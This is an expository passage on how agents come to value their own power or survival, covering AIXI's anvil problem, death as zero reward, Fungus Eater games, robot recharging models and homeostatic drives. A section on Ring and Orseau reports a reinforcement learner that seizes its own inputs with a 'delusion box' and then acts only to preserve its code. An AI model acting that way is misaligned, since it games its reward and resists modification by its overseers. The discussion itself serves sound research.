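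Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but does not think the game is running them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls agents of this kind "dualistic" and contrasts them with agents that are smaller than their world and made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it. Any real robot is the second kind of agent. Its battery is an object in the room and also powers its planning.

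The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* records Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI values an action by assuming that it will keep choosing the best available action at every later step up to its horizon. The calculation doesn't represent the computer that does the choosing, so AIXI's plans never include an event that stops it from choosing. If AIXI ran on a battery, it could learn that its camera image goes dark after the gauge runs low, but it would still plan as if it could keep acting after that.

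Hutter suggested using rewards to train AIXI not to drop an anvil on itself. A person would watch it and lower its reward as it started to lift the anvil. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, is not satisfied with this proposal. Once the anvil has landed, it is too late for punishment, so the trainer has to foresee each danger and teach AIXI about it beforehand. AIXI might also learn to leave anvils alone without understanding why they are dangerous.

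Several of Bensinger's readers thought his criticism of AIXI was too harsh. One pointed out that small children also lack an accurate idea of death, and that parents keep them alive by watching them. Another imagined AIXI running on machines in several cities. If one were destroyed, AIXI would lose its observations and actions in that city, and it could learn to protect the rest. A third proposed letting several approximations of AIXI watch one another, so that each could see what an anvil did to a machine like itself. The reply was that destroying one machine never ends another's inputs and only gives the survivor something new to observe. Bensinger granted that if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually arrive at one, the criticism would be "very wrong".

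Researchers have since proposed repairs to AIXI. One, described on the Alignment Forum, changes how AIXI behaves after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Engineers could then interfere with its controls harmlessly, and AIXI could learn that physical events sometimes change what it does, which would give it a reason to avoid anvils. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, which uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle so that the environments it considers can include agents like itself. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation. They also study a more direct repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, these predictions can fail even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the last action. They don't know whether the predictions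 would also fail when AIXI picks its own actions.

To plan well enough, the coffee robot needs only a model in which its wheels stop turning when the charge reaches zero, and its designers can build that in. AIXI could also consider the hypothesis that below a certain charge every reward is zero forever, whatever it does. This would steer it to the charger almost as well as understanding its own hardware would, but it would struggle to get evidence for the hypothesis before its charge fell that low. So a planner can't be relied on to discover by itself that it depends on power, however capable it is.

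### Death as a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that AIXI's mathematics already contains something that works like death. The probabilities of everything that might happen next normally add up to 1. In AIXI's hypotheses they can add up to less, because some programs stop producing observations and no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. Suppose that, after a certain action, a hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other one. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no observation comes, in which case AIXI would never act again, because it needs an observation before it can choose its next action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also interprets such a gap as the chance that the sequence ends at that point.

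AIXI calculates the value of a plan by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding up the results. It receives nothing after it dies, so a future in which it is dead adds nothing to the sum. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an environment with an inescapable "death-state" that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody chose 0 as the value of death; it follows from the way the sum works.

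If death counts as zero reward, whether an agent avoids it depends on the range of possible rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as some other action offers a positive expected reward. When rewards are all negative, between −1 and 0, death is better than any alternative, and the same agent will take a fatal action whenever one is available.

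Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can when one of the choices is to die. Suppose that three steps remain and that the agent can earn 0.5 on each by carrying on, or it can die now. Carrying on is worth 1.5 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes carrying on worth −1.5. Dying is still worth 0, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from, so it is now the better choice. If the three steps after death also lost 1 each, dying would be worth −3, and carrying on would still be better by 1.5.

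The coffee robot would not change its behaviour in this way, because its numbers are assigned to outcomes, and "no coffee" is an outcome whether or not the robot is running. If coffee counts as 0 and no coffee as −1, instead of 1 and 0, the expected value is −0.05 for charging first and −0.4 for leaving at once, so charging first is still better by 0.35. The reversal happens when an agent collects rewards only while it runs and its designers have not assigned a value to being off. They can prevent it by adding an explicit death-state and choosing its reward.

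Martin and colleagues suggest that giving a system negative rewards might be useful, because the system would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

They also show that surviving makes AIXI too confident that it is safe. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which each step carries a 10 percent chance of death and another that is identical except that no step is dangerous. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so they fall from even to about 0.35 to 1 after ten steps and about 0.12 to 1 after twenty. Only AIXI's death could raise them again, and AIXI learns nothing from its own death. An agent that never takes a risk doesn't become overconfident in this way, because both hypotheses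 predict that it will survive.

A robot that often goes out on a nearly empty battery and gets back could become overconfident for the same reason. But running out of power rarely destroys a robot. Someone usually finds and recharges it, and it can then learn from the failure recorded in its log.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with death. A program may stop making predictions while the world continues. They suggest treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a pessimistic rule that fills it with the worst possible rewards. If the worst reward is 0, this rule gives the same values as treating the gap as death. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the rule would fill the gap with −1s, and AIXI would no longer have a reason to seek the gap.

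A small example from the paper shows the difference. At every step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky one with a reward of 2 but a one in two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its size, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, while always taking the risk is worth 2 × (¼ + 1⁄16 + 1⁄64 + …) = ⅔. The agent therefore gives up the larger reward to keep receiving rewards, even though none of them are for survival. Under the pessimistic rule, the worst that can follow a gap in this environment is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy then gets at least 1 each time, plus an extra 1 whenever the environment keeps going, which makes it worth 1⅓, so the agent takes the risk. In this example, whether the agent derives a value for its own survival depends on what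 it assumes about the missing probability.

### When only survival is left

In most of these cases, the task limits how much staying on is worth. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a case with no task apart from survival. They put an agent's code inside its environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which earns 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't.

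Ring and Orseau then give a reinforcement learner a "delusion box", their name for any device that lets the agent alter its own inputs before they reach it. The best use of the box is to make the reward signal read 1 at every step. After that, nothing the agent does in the outside world can raise its reward. But something could rewrite its code and turn it into a simple program that leaves the signal at 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact. The survival agent is rewarded in the same way, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the agent can only be the original program or the simple one. They expect something similar of real reinforcement learners that gain control of their inputs.

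LeCun's point that the drive ends with the delivery wouldn't apply to such an agent, since it can always collect another step's reward. The usual remedy is to tie the goal to events in the world. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. That robot could increase the number without playing, but a robot whose utility depends on the games themselves gains nothing by doing so. Similarly, a coffee robot that values coffee on the desk gains nothing from a false reading that the coffee is there.

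Ring and Orseau also describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. Once the agent considers the deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" describes one agent that does not turn into a survival agent, which acts only to preserve its own code. This knowledge-seeking agent earns utility by making observations that rule out possible environments. It has no lasting use for the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs, because false inputs teach it nothing about the world. It still has to protect its code, because a damaged agent can't investigate anything, but staying intact earns it no utility unless it also learns.

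## When recharging pays and when running flat pays

According to Pfeifer's *The "Fungus Eater Approach" to Emotion* (1994), Masanao Toda invented the uranium-mining Fungus Eater in 1961. It works on an imaginary planet called Taros and eats wild fungi for energy. If its store of fungus runs out, it stops for good.

Toda used the robot to study how people plan. Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, explain that its only goal is to collect as much uranium as it can in its lifetime. It eats fungus only because eating usually leads to more uranium, though it may look like a greedy eater determined to stay alive. It would "die early without regret" if that brought in more uranium. Toda and Miyamae say that uranium has end value and fungus has means value, which is the distinction between final and instrumental value.

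The Fungus Eater meets all four conditions for working out a value for its own power. But eating whenever it can may not be best, because it could spend the same time mining.

### When eating costs more than it brings in

In the simplest version of Toda and Miyamae's game, the robot passes through a series of forks and can't turn back. Each step uses one unit of energy. At each fork, with probability *p*, one path has a piece of uranium and the other has a fungus containing *a* units of energy. Otherwise both paths are empty.

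A robot that takes the fungus gives up one piece of uranium but can travel *a* steps further. At each of those steps it has a probability *p* of finding uranium, so it gains *p* × *a* pieces on average. If *a* is 3 and *p* is 0.3, it gains 0.9 pieces, less than the one it gives up, so it should never eat. If it starts with 15 units of fungus, it will take 15 steps, collect 4.5 pieces of uranium on average and then run out of energy. If *p* is 0.5, it gains 1.5 pieces from each fungus, so it should eat as long as it will have time to use the energy.

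Toda and Miyamae tried this game on 197 students at Hokkaido University. A group of 24 students played three sessions with *p* at 0.3, and they often chose the fungus even though it could only lower their score. Toda and Miyamae thought they could hardly imagine a strategy further from the best one, but they didn't blame the students, because those who finished early had to watch other people play. If that explanation is right, the students wanted to stay in the game for its own sake, unlike the Fungus Eater.

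When fungi were more common, many students ate only if their store had fallen below a certain level, often about five units. Toda and Miyamae found that keeping a fixed reserve can be the best strategy when the game has a constant chance of stopping at each step, and the students knew that their session had to end at some point. It is not the best strategy for a game that goes on forever. In Toda and Miyamae's mathematics, the chance of the game continuing acts as a discount factor, a number that shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed.

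### Wawerla and Vaughan's model

Toda's robot has no reason to hurry. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out that the robot assigns the same value to collecting a kilogram of ore now as to sleeping now and collecting it tomorrow. It can also store unlimited fungus, so it could gather all the fungi on the planet before it starts to mine. Pfeifer added urgency by having the robot lose its job if it collected ore too slowly.

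Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, used a limited battery and a discount factor instead. Their robot works in one place and charges in another, so it can't do both at once, unlike a solar-powered robot that charges as it works. It earns a reward only for work, not for staying on. If its battery runs out away from the charger, it earns nothing more, but the model includes no separate penalty for stopping. Wawerla and Vaughan write that the robot and its owner are "indifferent to the lifespan of the robot".

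A second of work done at time *t* earns *β*^*t*, where *β* is the discount factor for one second. A reward loses half its value for every 39 minutes of delay when *β* is 0.9997, and for every 12 minutes when *β* is 0.999. Wawerla's reasons for discounting are that it makes the robot do its job promptly, that money is worth less to the owner if it arrives later, and that the robot will eventually break down. A *β* of 0.9997 could also represent a job that has a 0.03 percent chance of ending after each second.

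The rest of the model needs these symbols, some of which are simpler here than in the original:

- *c* is the time the robot spends charging in each cycle.
- *d* is the time it takes to travel between the charger and the work site, one way.
- *w* is the time it spends working in each cycle.
- *k*₁ is the energy that the robot gains in a second of charging, divided by the energy it uses in a second of work.
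- *k*₂ is the energy that it uses in a second of travel, divided by the energy it uses in a second of work.
- *T* is the length of a whole cycle.

The robot can work for as long as its charge lasts, less what it needs for travelling there and back:

*w* = *k*₁*c* − 2*k*₂*d*

A cycle consists of charging, two journeys and work:

*T* = *c* + 2*d* + *w*

The robot starts at the charger with an empty battery, so it begins work at time *c* + *d* and stops at time *c* + *d* + *w*. Adding up the discounted reward between those times gives the reward from the first cycle, *R*₀:

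*R*₀ = *β*^(*c* + *d*) × (1 − *β*^*w*) / (−ln *β*)

Work is worth more the sooner the robot does it, so the robot gains nothing by leaving for the charger with energy to spare. It should either leave when it has just enough charge to get there or keep working until the battery is flat.

If it always goes back to recharge, its second cycle is the same as the first but *T* seconds later, and is therefore worth *β*^*T* × *R*₀. The third is worth *β*^(2*T*) × *R*₀, and so on. The total for an endless series of cycles is

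*R*₀ × (1 + *β*^*T* + *β*^(2*T*) + …) = *R*₀ / (1 − *β*^*T*).

If it stays, it can spend the energy for the journey home on work. That energy is enough for *k*₂*d* more seconds, which earn a bonus, *R*₊:

*R*₊ = *β*^(*c* + *d* + *w*) × (1 − *β*^(*k*₂*d*)) / (−ln *β*)

The robot then stops forever with a total of *R*₀ + *R*₊. Wawerla and Vaughan's rule is that it should run flat if this total is at least *R*₀ / (1 − *β*^*T*), and otherwise recharge. Since both totals include *R*₀, the robot should run flat if the bonus *R*₊ is at least the reward from all later cycles, *R*₀ × *β*^*T* / (1 − *β*^*T*).

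Waiting a full cycle shrinks the bonus and the later rewards by the same factor, so the best choice is the same after every cycle. If it's best to recharge once, it's best to keep recharging indefinitely.

### A worked example

Suppose the journey takes 85 seconds each way, and the robot gains energy when charging and uses it when travelling, both at half the rate it uses energy when working, so that *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.5. The robot works for 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, in each cycle. Its two journeys use as much energy as 85 seconds of work, so it needs enough charge for 1,885 seconds of work. Charging takes twice that long, or 3,770 seconds. A cycle therefore lasts 3,770 + 170 + 1,800 = 5,740 seconds.

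By giving up the journey home, the robot can work for another 42.5 seconds. Whether this is worth more than every later cycle depends on *β*:

| *β* | Time for a reward to halve | Bonus for running flat, as a share of *R*₀ | Reward from later cycles, as a share of *R*₀ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 116 minutes | 0.022 | 1.290 | Recharge |
| 0.9997 | 39 minutes | 0.018 | 0.218 | Recharge |
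| 0.9992 | 14 minutes | 0.0104 | 0.0102 | Run flat, by a very small margin |
| 0.999 | 12 minutes | 0.0082 | 0.0032 | Run flat |

The bonus as a share of *R*₀ changes much less than the reward from later cycles, because the robot gets the bonus at once but has to travel and charge for more than an hour before it earns anything else.

Let one unit be the reward for a second of work done at the moment when the robot has to choose. The extra 42.5 seconds of work are worth about 42 units at a discount factor of either 0.9997 or 0.999. All the later cycles together are worth about 519 units at 0.9997 but only about 16 at 0.999. The two cases differ only in the owner's impatience, since the robot has the same battery, charger and need for electricity in both.

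Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that a rescue robot might do best to run flat, because the energy for the journey back could be better used to find people. They also mention NASA's Viking lander, which carried its energy supply to Mars because returning to Earth for fresh batteries would have cost far too much. Wawerla compares the choice to that between breeding once and dying, as Pacific salmon do, and surviving to breed again, as most mammals do.

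Owners usually care about losing a robot, if only because robots are expensive. In the example with *β* at 0.999, running flat is better by about 25 units, or about 25 seconds of work. If losing the robot is worse for its owner than losing that much work, the robot should go back to the charger. The robot doesn't need to value its own survival for this, because the owner can count the cost of replacing or retrieving it as part of the result.

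### Why a full charge may be too much

The example also assumes that the robot always charges for 3,770 seconds, which is a bad plan if the owner is impatient. At 0.999, a second of work is worth about 2 percent of its original value by the time the robot first reaches the work site. The robot would do much better to charge for about 11 minutes at a time and work for about four. Repeating this shorter cycle forever earns about 157 units, counted from the start, compared with about 125 for the best plan that ends with a flat battery. So at 0.999, a robot that can choose how long to charge should keep recharging, even though one that must follow the half-hour schedule should run flat.

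Charging for longer lets the robot work for longer, but it also delays the work. Suppose that the robot will do only one cycle. With *k*₁ at 0.5, each extra second at the charger adds half a second of work at the end and makes all the work start a second later. Wawerla and Vaughan derive the best charging time for this case:

*c* = (ln(1 + *k*₁) / (−ln *β*) + 2*k*₂*d*) / *k*₁

At a *β* of 0.9997 this comes to about 2,873 seconds, which gives the robot about 1,351 seconds of work. The last second of that work is worth two thirds as much as the first.

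They found no such formula for repeated cycles, but a computer can try every possible charging time and pick the best. The best time is shorter than for a single cycle, because a long charge also delays every later cycle.

Wawerla and Vaughan tested these predictions in a robot simulator. They modelled a small robot called Chatterbox, with a battery capacity of about 2.8 ampere-hours, in an office with one charger and one work site. The robot drew 2 amperes while driving and 4 while working, and it charged at 2 amperes. The journey between the charger and the work site took about 85 seconds, varying by up to six. The robot earned one unit for each second of work, but later work was discounted more.

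In one experiment the robot repeated its cycle for 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, with *β* at 0.9997. The researchers varied the charging time from trial to trial. The model predicted that charging for 1,219 seconds would earn the most, and the best time in the simulation was 1,170 seconds, about 4 percent less. The researchers attributed the gap to the varying journeys, which meant the robot had to carry some spare energy. When the robot did only one cycle, the best time in the simulation was 2,880 seconds, close to the predicted 2,873.

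In the model, the best charging time for repeated cycles is 1,219 seconds, about a quarter of the 5,040 seconds the robot would need to fill its battery from empty. Charging for that long each time earns about 751 units in the long run, while filling the battery each time earns about 413. Wawerla and Vaughan say that roboticists generally assumed a robot should recharge completely whenever it can, and that, as far as they knew, nobody in robotics had explicitly stated that this can be a mistake. A robot that valued charge for its own sake would tend to make the same mistake, and so would one with a simple built-in rule to charge fully whenever its battery falls below a fixed level.

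The last experiment compared running flat with recharging forever for values of *β* from 0.985 to 0.9999, using the best charging time for each value. The model predicted that recharging would be better when *β* was above 0.9979, and the simulation results closely matched this prediction. At 0.9979, a reward loses half its value in five and a half minutes. Few jobs are that urgent, so in this office a robot that can choose its charging time should nearly always recharge.

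The close match isn't very surprising, since the simulation shared most of the model's assumptions. It used a steady charging rate, whereas a real battery's rate depends on its temperature, its chemistry and how full it is. The robot also had the location of everything and its own rate of energy use. The experiments therefore support the calculation more than they show how a real robot would perform. But the main argument depends only on a reward that shrinks with delay and a robot that can't work while it charges.

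### Robots that learned to survive

Wawerla and Vaughan contrast their robot with the ones Andreas Birk described in 1996, which learned to survive in a closed environment. Birk's robots had to choose between recharging and fighting off competitors, and the measure of their success was how well they survived.

The environment came from a laboratory in Brussels. Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* describes small mobile robots and a charging station with a bright light on top. Lamps in boxes competed with the robots for the station's energy supply. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, which left more energy for charging. *Article from Luc Steels for the Festival Catalog* describes the lamps as "parasites" that grow back after a robot disables them. When all the lamps were at full strength, there wasn't enough energy left to recharge, and the researchers set up the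 experiment so that one robot couldn't survive on its own.

These robots also had work to do, but according to Constructor University it was "paid in energy". They dimmed the lamps in order to charge, whereas for Wawerla and Vaughan's robot, work is the purpose of charging. If no one but the robots had needed the lamps dimmed, the work would have achieved nothing beyond keeping the robots running. This suited researchers studying how animals and robots support themselves, but it would be of little use to an owner who needs a job done.

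The two kinds of robot would also choose differently in the worked example. Suppose a robot earns one unit for each second it is running, whether or not it is working. If it stays at the work site, it runs for another 42.5 seconds. If it drives to the charger, it runs for 85 seconds on the way and can then keep running indefinitely, so it should recharge however small *β* is. It would then stay at the charger, unless it had to fight for its energy as Birk's robots did.

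A robot can also learn how to divide its time. Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues used Q-learning with a companion robot, Miro-E, that had to balance managing its energy against engaging with its user. In Q-learning, a system learns from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation. Wawerla is wary of trial and error for such problems, because a robot may run out of energy before it learns how to avoid doing so. That objection is serious on Taros but matters much less in a living room, where somebody can carry the robot to its charger and let it try again.

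### When the job is about to end

Wawerla and Vaughan's calculation assumes that the robot could work forever, though they acknowledge that no real robot will. This assumption makes recharging look slightly better than it is. If a job has a known end, running flat can be the better choice even when the owner is perfectly patient.

Suppose the robot in the worked example doesn't discount future rewards and has just enough charge left to reach the charger or to work for another 42.5 seconds. To get more work done by recharging, it has to drive back for 85 seconds, charge for more than 170 seconds, return for 85 seconds and then work for more than 42.5 seconds, which takes more than 382.5 seconds in total. It should therefore stay and run flat if the job ends in five minutes, but go back to recharge if the job ends in an hour. This assumes that the owner won't need the robot again, or that someone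 will collect it afterwards. If another job is waiting and nobody will collect the robot, it has to take that job into account too.

The value of energy can change in the same way well before the last few minutes. *Optimal Strategies and Human Behavior in Fungus-Eater Game 4* (Nakahara and Toda, 1964) studies a version of the game in which the Fungus Eater knows exactly when its life will end, however much it eats. Fungi and uranium now turn up independently, so the robot sometimes finds a fungus without giving up any uranium. In one session, the chance of finding uranium at each step was 0.5, the chance of finding a fungus was 0.2, and each fungus contained three units of energy.

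Suppose the robot needs exactly one more fungus to last until the end, and it comes to a fork with a fungus on one path and uranium on the other. If it has one unit of energy left, it will starve after this step unless it eats. Eating leads to 1.5 pieces of uranium on average, while taking the uranium gives it only one. If it has ten units left, eating leads to 6 pieces on average, while taking the uranium leads to about 6.5, because the robot will probably find another fungus in time. With these numbers, it should eat if it has four units or fewer and otherwise take the uranium. The fungus always contains the same amount of energy, but the robot should give up a piece of uranium for it only when it is close to starving.

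Once the robot has enough fungus to last until the final day, it should take the uranium every time. Nakahara and Toda state this as a theorem. It holds because any extra fungus would be left over when the robot's life ended. The robot still burns a unit of fungus with every step, but collecting more has no value.

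## Drives that are built in beside the task

The Fungus Eater values energy only because its task requires it. Many designers add a separate mechanism that makes a robot look after its charge, rather than leaving it to work out the value of energy from its task.

One reason to build in a drive to recharge is that a robot can fail to work out the value of power, for example when its model leaves out the battery. Planning also uses capacity. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, calls it "onerous" because his proposed agent has a single world model and can plan only one complex task at a time. A robot planning a route through a crowded café may have no capacity left to think about its battery. A built-in drive needs only a signal that charge is low and a response to it, and it can run alongside the planning.

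When a drive no longer helps the task, how much harm it does depends on what it responds to and what it makes the robot do.

### Waiting for enough charge

In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe EcoBot-II, a robot that runs on flies. Bacteria from sewage sludge digest the flies in eight fuel cells, which slowly charge an energy store. The robot does nothing until the charge reaches a preset threshold. It then drives towards a light for two or three seconds, measures the temperature and sends the reading by radio. On average it moved once every 14 minutes and took six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer trials, one fly per fuel cell powered it for an average of 11 days, during which it travelled about two metres.

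The threshold controls when EcoBot-II uses energy, but the robot does nothing to get more. The experimenters supplied the flies and moistened the electrodes by hand. Ieropoulos and colleagues suggest that a later robot could catch its own flies with a scented trap that would use no electricity.

The robot would never move if the threshold were higher than the fuel cells could reach, or if it were so low that each burst was too weak to turn the wheels. Waiting longer than EcoBot-II did might help, since such fuel cells deliver a bigger burst after a longer rest. The researchers thought changing the timing could improve the robot's performance up to tenfold.

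### Grey Walter's tortoises

A robot that has to find its own power supply needs some link between its charge and its movements. By 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter had built such a link into two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains how they worked, using Walter's unpublished notes.

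Each tortoise had a photoelectric cell that turned with its steering and two vacuum tubes that amplified the cell's signal. In the dark, the tortoise wandered in loops. When the cell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped turning and the tortoise drove towards the light. A very bright light started the steering again, so the tortoise swerved away. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) calls this the "dazzle" state.

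Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. When a tortoise's battery was full, the lamp dazzled it and it turned away. As the battery ran down, its tubes amplified less, until the lamp no longer dazzled it and it drove straight in. The charger then disabled its motors until the battery was full, after which the lamp would make it leave again. Low charge changed the tortoise's behaviour by weakening the circuit that would otherwise have turned it away, without a battery gauge or any calculation about energy.

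It is doubtful that this worked in practice. A BBC newsreel told viewers that Elsie ran home when its batteries began to fail, but Holland thinks somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot. He knows of no record of a completely successful recharging cycle, and Walter himself expected most tortoises to "perish by the wayside" if left alone. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

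Better parts would not have removed every weakness. The circuit responds only to brightness, so a tortoise with a weak battery would also drive up to a bright lamp with no charger behind it. Walter explains that when the shell touches an obstacle, the amplifier becomes an oscillator that makes the tortoise push and turn, and the tortoise is no longer attracted to light. A tortoise wedged under a chair couldn't head for the hutch, however low its battery was.

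### A fixed charging threshold

A robot with a battery gauge can respond to its charge directly. Tucker's *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism* (2014) sketches such a controller. When a sensor detects low power, the robot looks for a charging station by following an infrared signal or a track. It keeps a score for each method and prefers the one that has worked better. Once docked, it charges until a timer runs out. The paper includes diagrams of the design but no trials.

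The coffee robot's rule of returning to its dock at 20 percent charge works in much the same way. It needs hardly any computation, but the right threshold depends on how far away the dock is. Suppose the robot can drive 10 metres on 1 percent of its charge, or 200 metres on 20 percent. If the dock is 300 metres away, the robot will run out of charge on the way. If the dock is 20 metres away, the robot will arrive with 18 percent left, having interrupted its work much sooner than necessary.

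The robot also needs a rule for when to leave the dock. If it left as soon as the gauge passed 20 percent, it would drive a few metres and turn back. Wawerla and Vaughan's calculation could give a good charging time, but only for the journey and urgency the designer assumed.

### Weighing need against opportunity

A fixed threshold does not adjust for other needs or for whether a supply is close. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby described needs in terms of essential variables, which are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for an organism or machine to survive.

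In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) gave a humanoid Nao robot two essential variables, energy and hydration. Each variable has an ideal value of 100, and its deficit is how far it has fallen below that. Both deficits grow by 0.4 points a second, and the robot "dies" if either one reaches 100. Red plastic balls count as food and green ones as drink. Each time the robot reaches out and takes a "bite", the matching deficit falls by 10.

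The robot chooses between eating and drinking by a cue-deficit rule, which weighs how low a store is against how near the supply seems to be. Lewis and Cañamero name McFarland and Spier, in 1997, among the earlier researchers who combined needs and perceptions in this way. The simplest method would be to multiply the deficit by the cue, but a hungry robot that couldn't see any food would then have no motivation to look for it. The formula in this robot avoids the problem by also counting the deficit on its own:

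motivation = deficit + (deficit × *α* × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, or zero if there is none. The number *α* sets how much the cue counts. The robot then acts on whichever motivation is stronger.

Suppose the robot is eating from a ball that gives a cue of 1, on an invented scale. It can't see any drink, and its drink deficit is 80, so its thirst is also 80. If *α* is 0.6, its hunger is 1.6 times its food deficit, and it will keep eating until that deficit falls below 50. If *α* is 0.1, it will leave when the deficit falls below about 73. These figures ignore the growth of the deficits during the meal. A high *α* makes the robot stay longer, but it has only 50 seconds to find a drink before it dies.

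Lewis and Cañamero tried three fixed values of *α* and one that varied. The varying *α* rose for a few seconds whenever the robot began to satisfy a need, which they intended as a simple model of pleasure. They ran each version ten times, for up to six minutes, in an arena two metres square. When all the balls were easy to see, the robot survived every run. The researchers then put a box in the middle, with food in one area and drink in another:

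| Setting | Deaths in 10 runs | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.1 | 9 | 65.7 |
| *α* = 0.35 | 2 | 52.8 |
| *α* = 0.6 | 4 | 50.6 |
| Varying *α* | 5 | 61.9 |

Discomfort combines the two deficits into one number, which is 100 for a dead robot. With *α* at 0.1, the robot died in nine of ten runs, usually because it hadn't eaten or drunk enough in one area to survive the search for the other. With *α* at 0.6, it had the lowest average discomfort but died in four runs, compared with two at 0.35. Lewis and Cañamero explain that it tended to keep reducing its smaller deficit while the larger one approached the limit. With only ten runs at each setting, the difference between two and four deaths could easily be chance, but the difference between two and nine probably isn't.

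In another experiment, the researchers made drink scarce, with two green balls and six red ones. Four of ten robots with the varying *α* died. When they also got an extra burst of "pleasure" after every drink, only one of ten died, although the drink was no more nourishing. With an extra burst after eating the plentiful food instead, three died. These numbers are small too, but the results suggest that a drive may work better if it exaggerates the value of something hard to find.

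The robot in these experiments had no task except to survive, and its "energy" was a number in a program. The researchers charged its real battery between runs. The results therefore concern the balance between two needs and don't show how a drive would affect a job. A designer could add a job by treating undelivered coffee as a third deficit, but would have to decide how fast that deficit should grow. A slow-growing deficit would seldom outweigh the need for energy, and a fast-growing one could keep the robot working until its battery died.

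### Reward for approaching a set point

Lewis and Cañamero had to program how the robot searched, approached and ate. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe how a system could instead learn which actions meet its needs. Their theory is based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal state steady. They proposed the theory to explain animal behaviour, but the mathematics also works for a robot.

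They define drive as a distance from an ideal state:

*D* = (Σ |*h*\*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*), summed over all the variables *i*.

Here *h*ᵢ is the present level of a variable, such as blood sugar or battery charge, and *h*\*ᵢ is its set point, or ideal level. The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

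*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose that the only variable is battery charge, counted in tenths of a full battery, and that the designer chooses a set point of 8. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from 8. Adding two tenths of a charge then has very different rewards:

| Charge before | Charge after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
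| 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

This robot has a strong reason to charge when its battery is low and a reason to stop at 8. If its designer had rewarded it for charging without penalising it for losing charge, it could have earned endless reward by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery. Keramati and Gutkin's formula prevents this because the penalty for losing charge cancels the reward for regaining it.

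The formula needs a discount factor to keep the robot out of danger. Suppose that the charge is 6. Going straight to 8 earns 4 points. Falling to 1 first loses 45 points, and then rising to 8 earns 49, for a total of 4. Without discounting, the two routes score the same, although one nearly empties the battery. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the detour is worth −45 + 0.9 × 49 = −0.9, while going straight to 8 is still worth 4. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted total of drive.

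A learner also has to survive its mistakes, which was Wawerla's worry about learning by trial and error. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at each of 1,500 steps. None got more than 61 units away from the set point, because every step in the wrong direction brought a penalty that made the learner less likely to repeat it. This is only partly reassuring for a robot, because the simulated learners could move back towards the set point at any step, whereas a robot can't recharge while it is far from its charger.

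The reward can also come from something that doesn't meet the need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by taste and smell before they digest it, which would explain why they seek out saccharin even though it has no calories. A robot that treated contact with its dock as a sign that it was charging could similarly stay on a dock that had lost power.

So far this robot has no job, so it would stay near its charger. Suppose that fetching a coffee uses one tenth of the battery and that the robot recharges in the next step. Starting at 8, it loses 1 point during the errand and gets back 0.9 when it recharges. It will therefore fetch the coffee if the designer makes each cup worth more than 0.1 points, but it will never leave if a cup is worth only 0.05.

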